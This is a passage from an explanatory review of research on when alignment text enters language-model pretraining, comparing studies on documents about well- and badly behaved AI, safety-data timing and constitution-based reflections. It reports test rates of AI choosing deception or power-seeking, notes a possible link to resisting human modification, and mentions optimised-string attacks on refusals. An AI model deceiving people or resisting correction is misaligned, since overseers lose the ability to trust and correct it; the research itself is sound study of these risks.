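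| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AI | Final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, far more than removing text about AI did. On questions without matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Most of the benefit remained after post-training.

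It is less clear that the models acquired a value. They only had to pick one of two options, and the documents described situations much like those in the test. When Tice and colleagues used fiction about kind and dependable AI characters, the benefit was much smaller. The documents about well-behaved AI hardly changed the models' scores on a general personality test, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models later trained on narrowly harmful data.

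A model can also get a low score without special documents. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size with more extensive post-training, made bad choices 15.2% of the time on the same test.

### Is late text powerful because it is recent?

The model trained on good documents throughout got about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the models trained on them late got only 500 million. Even so, the model given them in the final billion tokens of training made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model given them throughout. The gap is small enough to depend on the wording of the test. Among models trained with ordinary text about AI removed, those given the good documents late did better than those given them throughout when tested with one system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a question), but worse with the other three.

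Late text may have a strong effect simply because less training follows that could overwrite it. The results before post-training fit this explanation well, since documents changed the model more the later they came, whether they described good or bad behaviour.

Tice and colleagues twice raised the learning rate back to three-quarters of its original peak, at the start of midtraining and for the final billion tokens. If the rate had kept falling, the late documents might have had less effect, as probably happened with the late clean images in Pawlak's experiments. A developer who adds late text at a very low learning rate might therefore see less benefit.

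Some of the advantage of training on good documents late faded during post-training. The share of bad choices rose from 0.9% to 15.2% in the model trained on them last, but only from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model trained on them throughout. These changes are approximate because the prompts before and after post-training differed slightly. Good behaviour seems to have lasted better when the documents were spread out, possibly because some of them came early or because the model was trained on eleven times as many.

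### A bad start that did not make correction harder

The model that read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the model that read no extra documents, making bad choices 26.9% of the time compared with 34.9%. The same was true on the questions without matching documents (19.0% and 29.2%) and under every system prompt that Tice and colleagues tried. This is evidence against lasting damage from early bad examples, which should have made the model hard to correct.

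This also counts against the idea that only the amount of bad text matters. The model was trained on eleven times as many bad documents as the models that got them late, and those models finished at about 45%.

Post-training reduced bad choices by 24 percentage points in the model trained on bad documents throughout, and by 23 and 28 points in the two trained on them late. It reduced them by only 10 points in the model with no extra documents. Training on documents about bad behaviour may therefore have made post-training more effective, whether the documents appeared throughout pretraining or only late. The late models made more bad choices after post-training mainly because they made many more before it.

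The result is hard to interpret. Training a model cost about $35,000, so the researchers trained only one for each condition. The model that had bad documents in its data throughout also improved its score sharply early in midtraining, though the rate of bad documents had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why. The models first practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so learning the format may have affected the score.

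Post-training was also an imperfect correction, because its safety examples were mostly about users asking for dangerous or offensive material, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Examples closer to the test might have changed the ranking.

### Toxic data can make toxicity easier to suppress

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied toxic language. Developers often filter such language out of pretraining text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that this filtering makes a model less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it.

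Li and colleagues reasoned that a model which has read little toxic text may not represent toxicity separately from other ideas. A model represents many features as directions in its internal activity, and it usually has more features than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement as

entanglement = largest |cosine of the angle between its direction and any other feature's|

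A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, so a researcher can suppress that feature without affecting them. A value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature's direction, so suppressing one feature also suppresses the other.

The first experiment used tiny transformers with 12 features and 4 internal dimensions. Twelve feature directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, and even the best arrangement leaves some pair overlapping by at least 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of those features reduced the difference.

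Li and colleagues trained language models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained on more of these posts were better at detecting toxic text, but they also wrote more of it without further intervention.

Steering reversed part of this pattern. The researchers found the 30 attention heads whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. As the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose, toxicity at first became easier to suppress and steered models became less toxic, but beyond a certain share they became more toxic again.

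Steering suppresses the toxic behaviour, which is different from correcting a value, because the toxicity can return when the steering stops. The 4chan posts were also mixed in throughout training, so the experiment does not show whether toxic text has a different effect early in training than late.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an older paper, gives reason for caution. It reports that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that certain prompts could still elicit it. This raises the question of whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text it has read. A model can evidently behave better in ordinary use while keeping a tendency that an unusual prompt brings out.

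### Starting safety training partway through

Dylan Sam and colleagues varied the starting point more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. All the models trained on text that a filter had rated safe. For three of them, the researchers added harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model trained only on the safe text.

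Some of the models also learned to use a warning marker, which the researchers scattered through harmful passages. The marker made possible a method of generating answers called SafeBeam. Ordinarily, a model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. With SafeBeam, it works on ten possible answers at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker.

The best time to start safety training depended on how the model generated text. Models that began it after 20% or 60% of pretraining complied with harmful requests least often under ordinary generation, but starting from the beginning of pretraining worked best with SafeBeam. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe before post-training, which is consistent with the finding that filtering out toxic text leaves a model less able to recognise it.

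Sam and colleagues also found that safe and harmful text were easier to tell apart in the internal activity of the models that started earlier, especially those that had learned the marker. This would explain why SafeBeam, which relies on the model to predict the marker accurately, benefits from an early start, but a model that is better at recognizing harmful text doesn't necessarily have better values.

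SafeBeam, however, worked better in the models that started later, at 20% or 60%, against automated attacks that add a specially optimised string of text to a harmful request. With ordinary generation, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted these attacks.

### What happened after harmless fine-tuning?

Sam and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on harmless school mathematics problems. This test is the most relevant to whether early lessons last, but the paper describes the results inconsistently. In the abstract, the researchers favour starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining and say the benefits are clearest after this kind of fine-tuning. They favour starting after about 20% in the results section, and at 0% or 20% in the caption to the graph of these results.

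All three descriptions include 20%, so that is the safest reading for ordinary generation. The evidence for waiting until 60% comes mainly from the tests before fine-tuning. The descriptions agree about SafeBeam, where starting immediately was best both before and after fine-tuning.

The models that started safety training earlier also received more of it. The model that started immediately got 600 billion tokens, the one that started 20% of the way through pretraining got 480 billion, and the one that started at 60% got 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter as well because more safety text did not always produce a safer model. A moderate amount might work best whatever the timing, which weakens this argument. Li and colleagues found that kind of pattern with toxic data.

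All these models had read safe text before the safety training began, so none of them had a bad value to correct. The experiment tests when a model should first learn about harm, and the result suggests that some general learning beforehand can help.

### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues designed the comparison that best separates timing from amount. They began with a constitution, a list of 35 principles on topics such as honesty, harm and people's right to make their own decisions. Another language model then added a short first-person comment to each of 51 million pretraining documents, using these principles to reflect on what it had read so far. Half of the annotated text had been flagged as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text.

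These reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up only 0.55% of the training text. One model with 3 billion weights trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another trained on them only in the closing stage, a third at both times, and two not at all. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the same reflective voice.

To see whether the lessons carried over, the researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model with reflections throughout chose risky actions, such as deception, 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections, which did practically no better than a model with none.

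The models also ranked values differently. The two trained on reflections throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first, while all the others put learning and creativity first. For 80 pairs of values, the constitution implied which should rank higher. Their rankings matched it on 75% and 65% of these pairs, and the other models' rankings matched it on about 30%. However, with only 16 values in the ranking, no single model's score differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

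The improvement on dilemmas had one exception. The model with no reflections did best when the risky choice was to resist human attempts to modify the AI. These categories contained only 61 to 586 dilemmas each, so the result may not hold up. If it does, a model could learn good values early and still be more likely to resist human attempts to change them.

Timing mattered less for refusing harmful requests. Reflections added late in pretraining worked as well as reflections throughout, or slightly better, which Minder and colleagues attribute partly to recency. They also disabled the internal direction that produces refusals. All the models then complied with many more harmful requests, but those trained with reflections throughout still did better on the dilemmas. Refusing a request and preferring honesty therefore seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

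### Post-training brings the difference out

Before post-training, the model with reflections throughout made risky choices 2.8 percentage points less often than the model with none. After post-training, the gap was 18.2 points. On a separate test of the constitution's principles, the gap grew from 2.8 to 11.5 points. Early reflections therefore seem to have prepared the model to adopt certain values rather than making it act on them straight away.

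Minder and colleagues propose that the reflections create a character with the desired values, and that post-training then has to connect the assistant to that character. When they replaced the answers in the post-training conversations with ordinary ones, the advantage on dilemmas largely disappeared.

In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain principles and checked whether the models still cited them. The model with no reflections never did. The model with reflections throughout cited them 21% as often as it did after full post-training, so some of what it learned in pretraining had carried over into its behaviour as an assistant.

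Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the effect. Every model did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution test, though the models with reflections from the start stayed ahead. Refusal of harmful requests declined more. On one set of these requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training largely prevented the damage in every model.

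### How fair was the comparison?

The early and late models trained on the same reflections, but at different learning rates. The rate stayed at its peak for most of pretraining, then fell steadily to zero in the closing stage. The late model learned from its reflections at about half the peak rate on average, while the early model saw most of them at the full rate. Running the late stage at a constant rate would show how much this difference mattered.

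The paper's accounts of the closing stage also differ. In the main text, the researchers describe mixing the reflections into ordinary training, but in an appendix they describe replacing the usual closing stage with one in which only the reflections counted towards the loss. If the appendix is right, the late model missed some ordinary training, which might explain why the two models with a special closing stage did slightly worse on general tests.

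Minder and colleagues tried only one kind of post-training, with a fairly small set of short conversations, so the late model's failure also doesn't establish their conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". They varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60%, which made little difference on the dilemmas, but most safety examples teach a model to refuse requests rather than to weigh one value against another.

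The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, early reflections had an advantage of only about 4 points over late ones on the dilemmas, and all the models had similar priorities. The researchers see this as a sign that early lessons matter more in larger models. But with two sizes and one run of each, the difference between sizes could be partly chance. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs of the same model.

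### Why do the studies disagree?

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Documents about how AI systems behave | Explanations of harm, and refusals | First-person reflections on web pages |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights, about 550 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 600 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
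| Equal amounts early and late? | No | No | Yes |
| Main test | Choices in situations like those in the documents | Compliance with harmful requests | Dilemmas the reflections did not target |
| Best timing | Throughout, with the final stage close behind | Depends on how the model generates answers | Throughout for dilemmas, late for refusals |

Different amounts of text cannot explain why Tice and colleagues found late training so effective, because their late models were given far fewer documents than their early ones. Equal amounts would probably have made late training look even better and increased the disagreement with Minder and colleagues.

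Model size alone doesn't explain it either. If early lessons mattered more in larger models, their advantage should have been clearest in the experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, but it was small there.

The tests are a more likely reason. A late burst of documents may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar kinds of situations, including when to refuse. To learn priorities that carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas, a model may need more varied training, which it gets when the documents are mixed with all kinds of web pages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, late documents also worked well on questions without matching documents, with 12.6% bad choices compared with 9.6% when documents were spread throughout training. But those questions concerned the same sorts of AI risk, so they were a weaker test of generalisation.

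Post-training may explain much of the remaining difference between the two results. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on ordinary conversations and found little difference between spreading the lessons throughout pretraining and putting them at the very end. Minder and colleagues found a large difference, but only when the post-training conversations were written to match the reflections. A useful next experiment would be to give the models from *Alignment Pretraining* a matching post-training stage and see whether the gap between early and late documents grows.

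### No study stopped the lesson early

In all three studies, the lesson continued until the end of pretraining, whenever it began. This means that

length of the lesson = length of pretraining − starting point

Models that started training on values text earlier also trained on it over a longer period. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, they also saw more of it. Minder and colleagues kept the amount equal by packing the late reflections more densely, so their early model differed from the late one in spacing as well as in starting point. Spreading the text out might work better than concentrating it, even if the first part of pretraining has no special importance.

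To show that early lessons have a lasting effect, researchers would need to include reflections in only the first tenth or so of a model's pretraining and use ordinary text for the rest. The model might lose the values but relearn them faster, as Plantinga and colleagues' speech networks did with German.

The evidence about bad values has the same gap. No published study seems to have taught a language model bad values only at the start of pretraining and then tried to correct them. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI comes closest, but its training included those documents until the end of pretraining. Its improvement is a reason to doubt that bad examples in pretraining inevitably make a model harder to correct. It doesn't show what would happen if the bad examples stopped early and the model then trained on hundreds of billions of other tokens, building on what it had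 learned from those examples.
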